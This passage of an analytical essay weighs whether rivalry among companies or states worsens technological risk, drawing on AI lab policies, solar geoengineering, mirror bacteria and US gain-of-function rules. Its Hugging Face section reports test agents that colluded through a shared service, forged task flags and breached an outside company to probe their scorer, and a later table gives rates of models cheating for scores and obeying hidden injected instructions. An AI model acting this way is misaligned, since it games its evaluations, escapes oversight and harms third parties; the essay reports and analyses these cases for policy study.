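The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ noticeably for AI that can automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that every leading developer make a strong case that even teams backed by the most powerful governments couldn't use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. For itself, Anthropic promises ambitious security research, thorough records of its AI development, tests of its models' behavior and outside review of its risk reports. Some of its other commitments take effect only if it is confident that other relevant developers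 are keeping to the same standards.

Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it gave up the promise before any rival forced it to. These policies show that competition matters, but not how much, since a company can blame its rivals for a decision it wanted to make anyway.

Some former insiders think commercial pressure was already doing harm. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very advanced AI, left in May 2024 and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*). OpenAI also released its revised framework shortly after reports that it had greatly shortened its safety reviews, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

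### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company with a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, an organization that evaluates AI, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof.

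OpenAI intended the agents to work alone, but they shared a service for installing software, and some found that they could use it to leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

Many of these agents had impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that came up on the message board were among those 198. The agents worked out within hours how to generate the flags without doing the tasks, but expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. The attack was pointless because OpenAI's scorer didn't make that check.

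California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blamed a company culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI's spokesman replied that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

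There is good evidence that other labs have similar problems. Anthropic discovered that its own models had breached real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on hacking tasks, and all five tried to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. But all these models come from competing companies, so a problem they share could result from the technology, the competition or both. We can't separate the two because there is no similarly advanced developer without rivals to compare them with.

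OpenAI's account of its own mistakes is more informative. The technology's immaturity explains why the agents cheated and why nobody foresaw how they would get out, since they used previously unknown software flaws, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI wasn't watching them. The company already had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but didn't run it on these tests. OpenAI concluded that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. One of its teams had also noticed an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related security incident in early July didn't know how significant this was.

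Researchers have a good reason to remove some safeguards during such a test, because they can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to. They can still monitor the model while those safeguards are off.

However, OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20 percent more computing power, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A company racing its competitors has a reason to avoid that expense, but nobody has shown that this is why OpenAI left the monitoring off. Overconfidence or poor communication could have led a government laboratory to do the same.

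Wijk and colleagues couldn't settle this, because they spent only six days at OpenAI and had agreed not to cover earlier incidents in training or the company's planned remedies. OpenAI also let them publish only 30 verbatim excerpts of the models' reasoning, to protect its intellectual property. They acknowledged that they made some drafting decisions because they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in. The lawsuit could reveal more, since a court can order a company to hand over its internal messages.

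Afterward, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Competing companies can therefore accept delays, at least after an embarrassing public failure.

### When competition rewards safety

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can cause a "race to the bottom". But he thinks companies can also start a "race to the top", in which they compete to be safer. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) gives an example from hiring. When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few do, he says, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

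Amodei also says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead to keep to its mission. In 2022 it held back its first Claude model, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. In September 2025 it stopped selling to companies under Chinese control. One of its executives told the Financial Times that this would cost it hundreds of millions of dollars. These decisions show that the company will sometimes accept a loss on principle. But the delay in 2022 didn't prevent a race, and in 2026 Anthropic decided that it could no longer promise to pause on its own.

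A race to the top also depends on people being able to tell which companies are safer. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* report that Gray Swan, an AI security startup, began publishing comparisons of leading models in December 2026. One test measures how often a model cheats to get a high score instead of doing the task. Another measures how often attackers can take control of a model by hiding instructions in material it reads.

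| Model | Company | Cheated | Obeyed hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% | – |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | – | 2.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | – | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia | – | 94.3% |

(A dash means that the two reports give no figure.)

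The highest of these cheating rates is nearly 80 times the lowest, even though all the companies compete for customers, so competition leaves developers a lot of room to do better or worse. Google made both the model that cheated most and the one that best resisted hidden instructions, so results also vary within a company. Gray Swan developed 12 of its 17 tests with Nvidia, whose model did worst on hidden instructions, so the partnership didn't guarantee Nvidia a good result.

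These figures can't show whether competition makes AI safer or more dangerous overall, because every model in the comparison comes from a company with rivals. They also describe only finished products. OpenAI had the lowest cheating rate less than five months after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Customers can compare how products behave, but they seldom see how a company runs its internal tests, so a race to the top is more likely to improve the products than the tests.

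Commercial aviation shows how well such incentives can work. Worldwide, one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million or so between 2018 and 2022. Insurers pay for crashes, passengers avoid airlines they don't trust, and public investigators publish what went wrong. But strict government rules also apply to every airline and manufacturer, so the improvement isn't due to competition alone.

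Competition can undermine safety even in aviation. Boeing was competing with Airbus to sell fuel-efficient planes when it developed the 737 MAX. It installed software that could push the plane's nose down because of one faulty sensor, and left the software out of the pilots' manuals. Two crashes killed 346 people and cost Boeing around $20 billion, which gave it a strong incentive to be more careful. But such an incentive only helps if there is a next time and everyone knows whose product failed. Those conditions might not hold for an engineered pandemic, which might kill millions before anyone knew where it came from.

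Insurers are less help with new dangers because they have little experience on which to base prices, and they don't reward anyone for reducing a risk they won't cover. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

### Faster spread and military use

Joy was right that commercial technologies usually spread faster. Eighty years after the first atomic bomb, nine states have nuclear weapons. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users after two months. Part of the difference is physical, since people can copy software but have to enrich uranium. Companies also have a reason to find as many customers as they can.

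A company without rivals would probably spread a technology more slowly. Suppose 100 people want a product that costs almost nothing to supply, and the most that each would pay ranges from $1 to $100. Competing companies would push the price toward zero, and nearly everyone would buy. A single seller would earn the most by charging about $50 and selling to about half of them. If each user had the same small chance of causing a disaster, the single seller's higher price would roughly halve both the risk and the number of people who benefited.

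Joy also thought that nuclear technology had divided fairly clearly into commercial and military uses, and that the new technologies would not. He overstated how clear the nuclear division had been. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

His prediction has held up well for AI. By August 2025 Anthropic had a $200 million deal with the US Department of Defense, according to The Decoder, and OpenAI had dropped its ban on military uses. Military use of commercial AI makes an agreement to restrict the technology harder to verify, because inspectors can't assume that an ordinary data center is harmless. But they would have the same problem if governments owned the data centers.

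### Companies that want to cool the planet

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for instance with fine particles high in the atmosphere. It could reduce the harm from global warming, but it might also change rainfall in countries that never agreed to it. Harvard researchers spent years planning a small outdoor experiment that would have released at most about two kilograms of particles. They set up an advisory committee and consulted people about the experiment. After Indigenous Saami leaders and environmental groups in Sweden objected, the researchers postponed a test flight there that would have released no particles. Harvard ended the project in 2024.

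In 2022, the entrepreneur Luke Iseman launched balloons carrying a few grams of sulfur dioxide from Mexico without asking permission. His startup, Make Sunsets, then began selling "cooling credits" for the gas, one gram of which it claims offsets the warming from a ton of carbon dioxide for a year. Mexico announced a ban on such experiments in January 2023, but the company continued in the United States.

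Iseman's balloons were physically harmless. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo released about 15 million tons of sulfur dioxide and cooled the Earth by about half a degree Celsius. Matching that release would take 15 billion balloons carrying a kilogram each. But the episode shows that the person who goes ahead may be the one who consults the fewest people. Iseman had no close rival pressing him to hurry, so competition doesn't explain what he did.

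A larger company, Stardust, raised $60 million in October 2025 to develop a reflective particle whose composition it had not yet disclosed. It says only governments should decide whether to use the particle, but its investors will profit only if governments buy it, so the company has a reason to play down the risks. A company could also go bankrupt during a cooling program. If nobody took over, the particles would fall out of the air within a year or two, and the warming they had masked would return quickly.

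A public program might survive such a failure more easily, since governments can raise taxes. But a government could also begin without its neighbors' consent, and it would be much harder for them to stop it than it was for Mexico to stop a startup.

### Would states or a single developer be safer?

Each of the other settings removes some of these dangers and adds others.

| Setting | Hiding dangers | Cutting safety to win | Spreading the technology | Military use |
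|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival companies | Strong motive, but rivals, staff and courts can expose them | Strong pressure when first place is very valuable | Fast | Common, since armies are good customers |
| Rival states | Strong motive, and the legal power to keep secrets | Strong pressure, especially in wartime | Slow until spies or allies pass it on | Often comes first |
| One company | Strong motive, and few outsiders able to check | Little pressure, though it still neglects harm to others | Slower, at higher prices | Likely, and the army has no other supplier |
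| One public or international project | Depends on whether it publishes its work | Little pressure from rivals, but political deadlines remain | Slow if it controls access | Depends on who governs it |

Rival states are probably more dangerous than rival companies in one important way. A government can impose the same rules on all the companies in its territory, and a court can punish violators. California is asking a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press. No comparable authority stands above the major powers. The worst secret weapons programs, including the Soviet biological weapons program, have belonged to states. This doesn't prove that companies would have behaved better, since they had no market for such weapons.

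A single public project wouldn't necessarily be cautious either. The Manhattan Project was started out of fear of a German bomb, but it continued after Germany surrendered. Joy recounted that some of the physicists thought the work should perhaps stop, but their leader, Robert Oppenheimer, argued for continuing. Joy thought the project most likely continued because of momentum, as the first test was almost ready.

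Oppenheimer was worried enough about that test to arrange a possible evacuation of part of New Mexico. By Joy's account, one calculation put the chance that the atmosphere would catch fire at three in a million, though Teller said he later ruled this out. Almost none of the roughly 2.3 billion people alive at the time knew about the risk, which amounted to an average of about 7,000 deaths.

International projects can be more open, but they still tend to judge their own risks. Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider might create something that would destroy the Earth. Five physicists wrote the main safety review, published in 2008, and four of them worked for CERN, the European laboratory that built the collider. Their reasoning was sound, and because they published it, physicists elsewhere could check it.

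The greatest worry about a single developer is how much power it would have. If one organization controlled an AI far more capable than any other, its own government might be unable to restrain it. The Los Angeles Times reported that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, have written that the safer future is one where power is "broadly distributed". OpenAI has a commercial interest in that view because it sells AI to the public, but the concern is still reasonable. However, a few capable developers may be enough to guard against it, and in many of the race models each additional developer increases the risk of an accident.

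Rivals, whether companies or states, are therefore dangerous when most of the harm would fall on outsiders, coming first is worth a great deal, outsiders can't see what precautions they take, and no authority can make them all slow down together. Airlines meet few of these conditions, while nuclear powers in an arms race meet all of them. Companies building the most advanced AI meet the first two, and outsiders can't see many of their precautions. Governments could still gain the power to make companies within their own borders slow down together, which would be much harder to do for a race between states.

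## Degrees of restraint, from abandoning a field to banning one experiment

A government that can make developers slow down still has to decide what to forbid. It could close a whole field or stop a single experiment. It helps to separate these options because many arguments against closing a field are weak against stopping one experiment.

| Measure | What it forbids | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Giving up a field | All work in an area, including the useful work | Abandoning nanotechnology |
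| Giving up one application | One product or experiment, while the rest of the field goes on | Never building machines that can reproduce in the wild |
| Moratorium | Some work, until a set date or until conditions change | Building no such machines until defenses exist |
| Funding ban | Paying for some work out of a particular budget | Refusing government grants for making viruses more contagious |
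| Limits on publication | Sharing certain results or methods | Keeping a deadly virus's genome out of public databases |
| Licensing | Working without permission | Making laboratories register before they handle anthrax |
| Differential technological development | Nothing in itself, since it changes the order in which technologies arrive | Paying for better vaccines before risky virus research |

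Ray Kurzweil calls giving up one application *fine-grained relinquishment*. The table runs roughly from strict to mild, but circumstances can change the order. A ban on government funding stops nearly all research in a field that only governments fund, but very little in one that companies mostly fund. Similarly, a licensing requirement is in effect a ban if the licensing office never grants a license.

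Differential technological development, which Bostrom named in 2002, reduces risk by changing when technologies arrive. Suppose a method for making a dangerous germ will arrive in 10 years and a defense against it in 15, and each year in between carries a 2 percent risk of disaster. The total risk over the five-year gap is about 9.6 percent. If governments delay the method by two years and get the defense two years sooner, the gap shrinks to one year and the risk to 2 percent. Delaying both by two years would not change the risk.

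*Differential Technology Development* (2022), by Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues, describes three kinds of technology worth speeding up: those that make a dangerous technology safer, those that defend against it, and substitutes that do the same job with less risk. The approach depends on speeding these up without also speeding up the dangerous technology, which Kurzweil doubted was possible for whole fields.

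### Why Kurzweil rejected giving up whole fields

In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) described his disagreement with Joy as one about the "granularity" of relinquishment. His central objection was that useful and dangerous technologies come from the same knowledge. He quoted and agreed with Kaczynski's argument that people can't remove the bad parts of technology and keep the good ones, because progress in medicine depends on chemistry, physics, biology and computing. Kaczynski concluded that people should give up all technology, but Kurzweil thought they should give up very little.

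Kurzweil added that nobody could cancel nanotechnology as a single project, because many groups with different goals were all making things smaller. Like Max More, he expected a ban to drive the work underground and leave it to the least responsible people.

The objection is strongest against limits on general knowledge. Someone who learns to grow human cells for vaccine research also learns much of what it takes to grow a virus, and no rule can keep one skill and remove the other. The objection is much weaker against a ban on a particular end product, since vaccine research doesn't require anyone to build a more contagious smallpox.

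Kurzweil's own example supports this distinction. He called nanotechnology the inevitable result of a trend toward miniaturization. Chipmakers have since continued the useful work, shrinking parts of their transistors to a few nanometers, and nobody has built the dangerous product, an assembler. But nobody banned assemblers, so this doesn't show whether a ban would have worked.

His warning about underground work depends on how much the work costs. One person can write a computer virus alone, so a ban may leave that work to criminals. A project that needs many specialists and a billion dollars is hard to hide, and few criminals could pay for it, though a government could.

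### Machines that can't live in the wild

Kurzweil's example of relinquishment "at the right level" was a rule from the nanotechnology guidelines that the Foresight Institute drafted after a 1999 workshop. The rule forbids artificial replicators that can reproduce in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Designers could comply by making a machine depend on a fuel or ingredient that doesn't occur in nature. Kurzweil also favored the "broadcast architecture" of the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, in which machines have to get the instructions for copying themselves from a secure central computer instead of carrying them.

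The rule would restrict industry very little, because a factory has no need for machines that can survive in a forest. But the guidelines are voluntary, and nobody has had to give anything up to follow them, because nobody can build a replicator yet. They also protect better against accidents than against attacks. Once a working replicator exists, an attacker might only have to redesign it to work without its artificial ingredient, which is probably easier than inventing a replicator from nothing.

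Kurzweil thought broader bans would distract people from developing defenses. "This is a race, and there is no alternative," he wrote in a passage that appears in the Foresight Institute's *Fine-grained relinquishment of nanotechnology*.

### The 1918 flu genome

In 2005 Joy and Kurzweil found a case they agreed on. That October, scientists published the last genes of the 1918 flu virus, which killed roughly 50 million people, and another team reported that it had rebuilt the live virus. The full genome went into a public database. In *Recipe for Destruction*, a New York Times opinion piece, Kurzweil and Joy (2005) called this "extremely foolish". They argued that the genome was in effect a weapon design, and that publishing it was more dangerous than publishing plans for an atomic bomb, because a bomb also requires rare materials. They wanted scientific organizations worldwide to agree on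 limits to such publications, and governments to fund a huge program of defenses against viruses.

This was fine-grained relinquishment applied to knowledge. Flu research would have gone on, with one set of data restricted.

The scientists expected the genome to help others recognize dangerous changes in bird flu, and the US government's biosecurity advisers supported publication. A release today would probably be much less deadly than the 1918 pandemic because of modern flu drugs and people's immunity to related strains. These are good reasons to think Kurzweil and Joy overstated the danger.

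But they don't show that immediate publication was wise, because a database that withholds a genome can still release it later, while publication can't be undone. Making a virus from its genome has become cheaper since 2005, and AI can now explain many of the steps. Still, secrecy might only have delayed access to the genome, because the researchers had recovered the genes from preserved tissue, including that of a victim buried in Alaskan permafrost, and another team could have done the same.

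### Mirror bacteria and why their would-be makers changed their minds

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. An enzyme that fits one form usually can't fit the other, just as a left-hand glove doesn't fit a right hand. Life on Earth builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins almost entirely from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would be like an ordinary bacterium with all these molecules reversed. Nobody has made one, and evolution couldn't produce one, because it works in small steps and all the molecules would have to be reversed at once.

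In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest daring projects for the US National Science Foundation to fund. Mirror bacteria were a leading candidate, according to journalist Stephen Ornes's article *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. That year, Open Philanthropy began funding Kevin Esvelt to study biological risks, including those of mirror life.

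In December 2024, 38 scientists concluded in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). They wrote that most of them had at first doubted that the risk was serious. Creating mirror bacteria had been a long-term goal for some of them. Kate Adamala, one of the 38, halted her research into mirror cells, ZME Science reported.

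They changed their minds after working through what such a bacterium would meet outside a laboratory:

1. It could probably find food. Many bacteria, including *E. coli*, can live on nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form, and these are common in nature and inside animals.
2. It could get into bodies. Ordinary bacteria often slip through tiny breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system normally kills them.
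3. The immune system might not respond properly. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted the cutting-up that immune cells rely on to recognize an invader, and they didn't reliably trigger antibodies.
4. Few things would kill it outdoors. The viruses that attack bacteria couldn't infect it, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might not be able to digest it.

A mirror bacterium might therefore spread like an invasive species and also infect people, animals and plants. Adamala and colleagues couldn't rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species.

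Treatment would help only a little. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that most antibiotics would fail because they also depend on the handedness of molecules. A few would work, and scientists could probably develop vaccines, but nobody could treat every vulnerable species.

Engineers could make a mirror bacterium depend on an artificial nutrient, the kind of safeguard the Foresight guidelines would accept. Adamala and colleagues would still forbid the bacterium because it might evolve a way around the safeguard. Once it existed, another scientist could also remove the safeguard fairly easily or repeat the work without it.

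### What would remain permitted

Adamala and colleagues recommended no new restrictions on making mirror molecules for other purposes. The body breaks these molecules down slowly, so they could serve as long-lasting drugs, and they can't reproduce if spilled. The scientists also want most research on building artificial cells of ordinary handedness to continue.

Kurzweil's objection has some force here, since a mirror bacterium would combine these two useful lines of research. BBC Science Focus reports that some experts worry about this combination. But both lines have uses that don't require combining them. Adamala and colleagues would stop the work shortly before the two are combined, by preventing anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of a cell's mirror proteins.

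The main practical reason to want mirror bacteria is to make mirror molecules. WHO thinks better chemical methods could make these molecules instead. Chemical synthesis would then be a substitute in Sandbrink's sense, but an awkward one, because every improvement in it also makes the parts of a mirror bacterium easier to produce.

Most estimates put mirror bacteria at least ten years away. In *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025) thought a concerted effort costing $500 million to $1 billion, perhaps with help from AI, might create them sooner. The geneticist George Church said that "somebody who is sufficiently mischievous" could already start from published work, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*.

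### Doubts about the danger

Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, expects mirror bacteria to be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" and not to survive well, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. Much of the food around them would have the wrong handedness. The Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025) records another doubt, which experts raised at a British government meeting. Reversed molecules might hide a bacterium from the immune system but might also stop it from invading cells as some germs do, and nobody knows which effect would matter more.

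Ellington's point is more reassuring about soil and seawater than about the inside of a body, where a bacterium that the immune system ignores would face few competitors and could do harm even if it grew slowly. Engineers could also enable mirror bacteria to eat ordinary sugar.

Researchers could learn more without making a mirror bacterium, for instance by testing how animals respond to mirror molecules. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) reports that speakers at a 2025 workshop suggested such tests and said that significant evidence was still missing. But the British experts thought many of the risks would remain unknown unless somebody created mirror life, the one experiment that might be impossible to undo.

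The doubts would matter more if mirror bacteria promised great benefits. Even if releasing them had only a 1 percent chance of killing a tenth of humanity, it would cause 8 million deaths on average, and a cheaper way to make certain drugs would hardly justify that.

### Where to stop: the mirror ribosome

Scientists who agree that nobody should make mirror bacteria still disagree about which steps toward them should also be off limits. They argue mostly about mirror ribosomes. According to the Centre for Future Generations, a mirror ribosome could mass-produce mirror proteins, but building one requires mirror proteins. In 2022 the Chinese researchers Yuan Xu and Ting Zhu reported making mirror versions of the ribosome's RNA, which accounts for most of its mass, leaving more than 50 proteins to make.

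WHO notes that some scientists consider the mirror ribosome a red line. Ellington told the National Academies workshop that it might be one, though he doubts that mirror bacteria would thrive. He thought researchers might combine it with other molecules into a system that copies all its own parts, and enclose that system in a membrane. Other speakers thought there could be large technical obstacles between a mirror ribosome and a living cell, and one thought it was too early to choose ways of reducing the risk.

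The drawbacks of giving up mirror ribosomes depend on how good chemistry becomes. The British experts said that chemists can't yet make some of the most promising mirror molecules in large amounts. If WHO is right that better methods could meet the need, patients would lose little. Otherwise they could miss out on some useful drugs, although stopping at the ribosome would leave more room for error than stopping just before the finished cell.

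The British experts also suggested limiting the length of mirror DNA. Strands used as drugs are usually under 100 units long, while the smallest genome that has kept an artificial version of a natural cell alive has about 530,000. A limit of 10,000 would not affect these drugs, though it could hinder plans to store data in mirror DNA. Someone could also evade the limit by joining 53 permitted pieces into a genome of that size. Adamala and colleagues therefore suggested considering a system to monitor who buys the ingredients.

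### From a warning to rules

Official bodies responded quickly to the warning. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, and several American funders said they would not fund attempts to create mirror life. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life*, a March 2026 brief for the Secretary-General, rates the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as "extraordinarily high". It calls for a global forum to agree on red lines well before anyone can cross them.

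None of this binds a scientist who has other funding. Contributors to Think Global Health said they knew of nobody still trying to create mirror life, but Cuéllar and colleagues warned that some scientists have an interest in protecting research that could lead to it.

In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a 2026 report from the research organization RAND, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues argue that prevention has to come before anyone creates the first mirror organism, because containment might be impossible once it exists. They want the United States to promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects that another country is doing so. A country gives up unusually little by making this promise alone, because having its own mirror bacteria would not protect it from anyone else's. Kalra and colleagues worry that some government might still imagine it could control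 mirror bacteria as a weapon, despite the Biological Weapons Convention. They recommend open scientific work with rivals, especially China, because secrecy would create suspicion.

### The American policy of July 2026

The United States went further than a recommendation that month. Its new policy ends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which gives a germ new or stronger abilities that make it more dangerous. Scientists have done such work to learn how germs might evolve and to prepare vaccines. The United States Government (2026) defines the forbidden research by its results. It must aim at, achieve or run a "substantial risk" of at least one of these:

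1. making a biological agent more harmful, which a footnote extends to creating mirror organisms
2. disrupting useful immunity or the protection from a vaccine
3. helping the agent resist treatment or escape detection
4. making it hardier, more contagious or easier to spread
5. changing which species or tissues it can infect
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. creating or rebuilding an extinct or eradicated agent

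The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as enough hospital admissions to overwhelm the health system. The last item on the list covers rebuilding the 1918 flu virus, though its genome has been public for 21 years.

A separate category, "potential" dangerous research, covers experiments in which experts would expect one of the results with a "non-trivial likelihood". These experiments can still receive funding if an independent board finds that they don't meet the definition of dangerous research. The policy gives no numbers, so if experts thought an experiment had a 5 percent chance of making a virus more contagious, a scientist could reasonably wonder whether that was a substantial risk, which would rule out funding, or only a non-trivial one.

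Scientists must judge their own proposals and confirm the result in writing. If an experiment may have crossed into restricted research, they must stop it at once and report it within 24 hours. A scientist or university that breaks the rules can lose current federal funding and be barred from new life sciences grants for up to five years. False statements could also lead to claims under a federal fraud law, according to the legal site Mondaq.

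The policy applies indirectly to some privately funded work. A university that takes federal life sciences money must check all its research in the field and report each year any privately funded work in either category. Institutions without federal money are only strongly encouraged to do the same, and warned that not doing so may hurt their chances of federal funding later. Extending the ban to everyone would require new legislation.

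This leaves a gap where Joy would have expected trouble, because the policy would not stop a company that never wanted federal money. John Glass, one of the 38 authors, told Noema that he could imagine a drug company promising to build mirror life that was completely safe.

The policy also fits poorly with part of RAND's advice, because it bars federal funding for life sciences research in "countries of concern". Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that these countries include China. American and Chinese scientists can still meet and compare findings, but the United States can't pay for joint experiments in China that might build trust.

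### The argument over breadth

ASM (2026), the American microbiologists' society, objected that the policy had broad definitions, an ambiguous distinction between dangerous and potentially dangerous research, and high penalties. It feared the policy would weaken the country's preparations for outbreaks. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, said the government should instead invest in safer facilities and training, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

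The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch supported tighter control but said that agencies could apply the policy in ways that ranged from "too permissive to too restrictive" (SEJ, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Some evidence supports his concern about overreach. In 2025, after an order from President Trump, agencies suspended 40 projects that might have involved dangerous gain-of-function research. Huxiu reports that about half of these concerned tuberculosis, a slow-spreading, treatable disease, and that the suspensions also included some antibody research.

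The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson defended the policy, pointing out that its categories closely follow the respected 2004 Fink report and arguing that no list of germs could cover everything researchers might create. He is right that lists go out of date, and an old one would not have included a mirror bacterium. But the Fink report used its categories to decide which experiments needed review. Broad categories work well for that because a mistake causes some paperwork and delay, whereas using them to decide what to forbid can end a useful project by mistake.

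### What makes a line possible to draw

Mirror bacteria are a much better candidate for relinquishment than the fields Joy named in 2000. They are a distinct end product, so scientists can say what they are giving up without predicting how an experiment will turn out. Scientists would also lose little by giving them up. Anyone trying to make them would have to take expensive and unusual steps that others might notice.

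| What a rule would forbid | Is it a distinct product? | Lost benefits | Could others see it coming? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicators that can live in the wild | Yes | Very small | Unknown, since nobody can build one |
| Publishing the 1918 flu genome | Yes | Some help for flu research | Yes, if journals and databases checked first |
| Mirror bacteria | Yes | Small | Probably, while they need large budgets and rare supplies |
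| Mirror ribosomes | Yes | Disputed | Less easily, since the work resembles ordinary drug research |
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | No, it depends on likely results | Possibly large | Often not, since a small laboratory may be enough |

Gain-of-function research is the hardest to fit into a simple rule because the same experiment may be harmless or disastrous, depending on what the germ turns out to do. It may still need strict control, but people have to judge each project separately. Advanced AI is also hard to fit into a simple rule because its abilities grow by degrees, which is one reason some proposals focus on how fast it is developed.

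It can also become impossible to notice that someone is approaching the line. An attempt to build a mirror bacterium would stand out today, partly because few suppliers sell the ingredients and the work would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Both barriers will weaken as mirror drugs become more common. Adamala and colleagues want governments to review the rules regularly as new ways to build one emerge, and to make sure that anyone who tries still faces several difficult and expensive steps.

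## Whether a technology can be held back at all

A rule against mirror bacteria would achieve little if somebody was bound to make them anyway. Many people believe this about every powerful technology, and it is one of the most common replies to Joy. It combines three claims:

1. Whatever can be built will eventually be built.
2. If we stop, others will carry on.
3. Stopping therefore only hands the technology to worse people.

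Each claim needs its own evidence. Someone can accept the first but reject the other two, because a technology that is certain to arrive might arrive much later if people tried to delay it.

### "Eventually" can be a long time

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, stated a careful version of the first claim, which he called the technological completion conjecture. Unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, it holds, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He reasons that neglected technologies keep getting easier to develop. Better instruments and understanding reduce the work required until even a tiny project could succeed, or somebody reaches the same capability by another route.

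He wrote that the conjecture could be false if a technology were physically possible but so difficult that no amount of effort would produce it, or if people could develop it but never did, even though research continued elsewhere. Someone could accept the conjecture and still expect development to stop before it was complete, for instance because civilization collapsed.

Even if the conjecture is true, it does not imply that whatever can be built will be built. Bostrom noted that people may obtain a capability without ever using it. Japan and Germany could both build nuclear weapons, but neither has.

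The conjecture also includes no dates. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each year that somebody will build a certain dangerous machine, which makes the average wait ten years. If a treaty cuts the yearly chance to 5 percent, the chance that somebody builds the machine within a century is still 99.4 percent. But the average wait doubles to 20 years, and the chance of getting through the next ten years without the machine rises from 35 to 60 percent. The value of the extra time depends on what people do with it, such as developing a vaccine. Bostrom agreed that even if every capability is obtained, the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive.

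Useful technologies can also arrive late when nobody is trying to stop them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria. Nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year at the time.

### Would others carry on, and would that be worse?

Kurzweil based the second claim on economics, writing that giving up technological advancement would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations". Max More, writing for the Extropy Institute, pointed to nuclear weapons, which had spread even though they are terrifying and relatively easy to detect.

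Nuclear weapons are a weaker example than More believed. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and today nine do. Efforts to contain them did not stop the spread but may well have slowed it a great deal.

Followers often learn from the leader, so the second claim is also wrong to treat other people's progress as independent of ours. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) gives the example of the Smyth Report, a semi-technical account of how the United States had made the atomic bomb, which the US government published in August 1945. The Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had supported publication because he thought the report would be of little use to the Soviets. A leader who stops, or at least stops publishing, gives followers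 less to copy.

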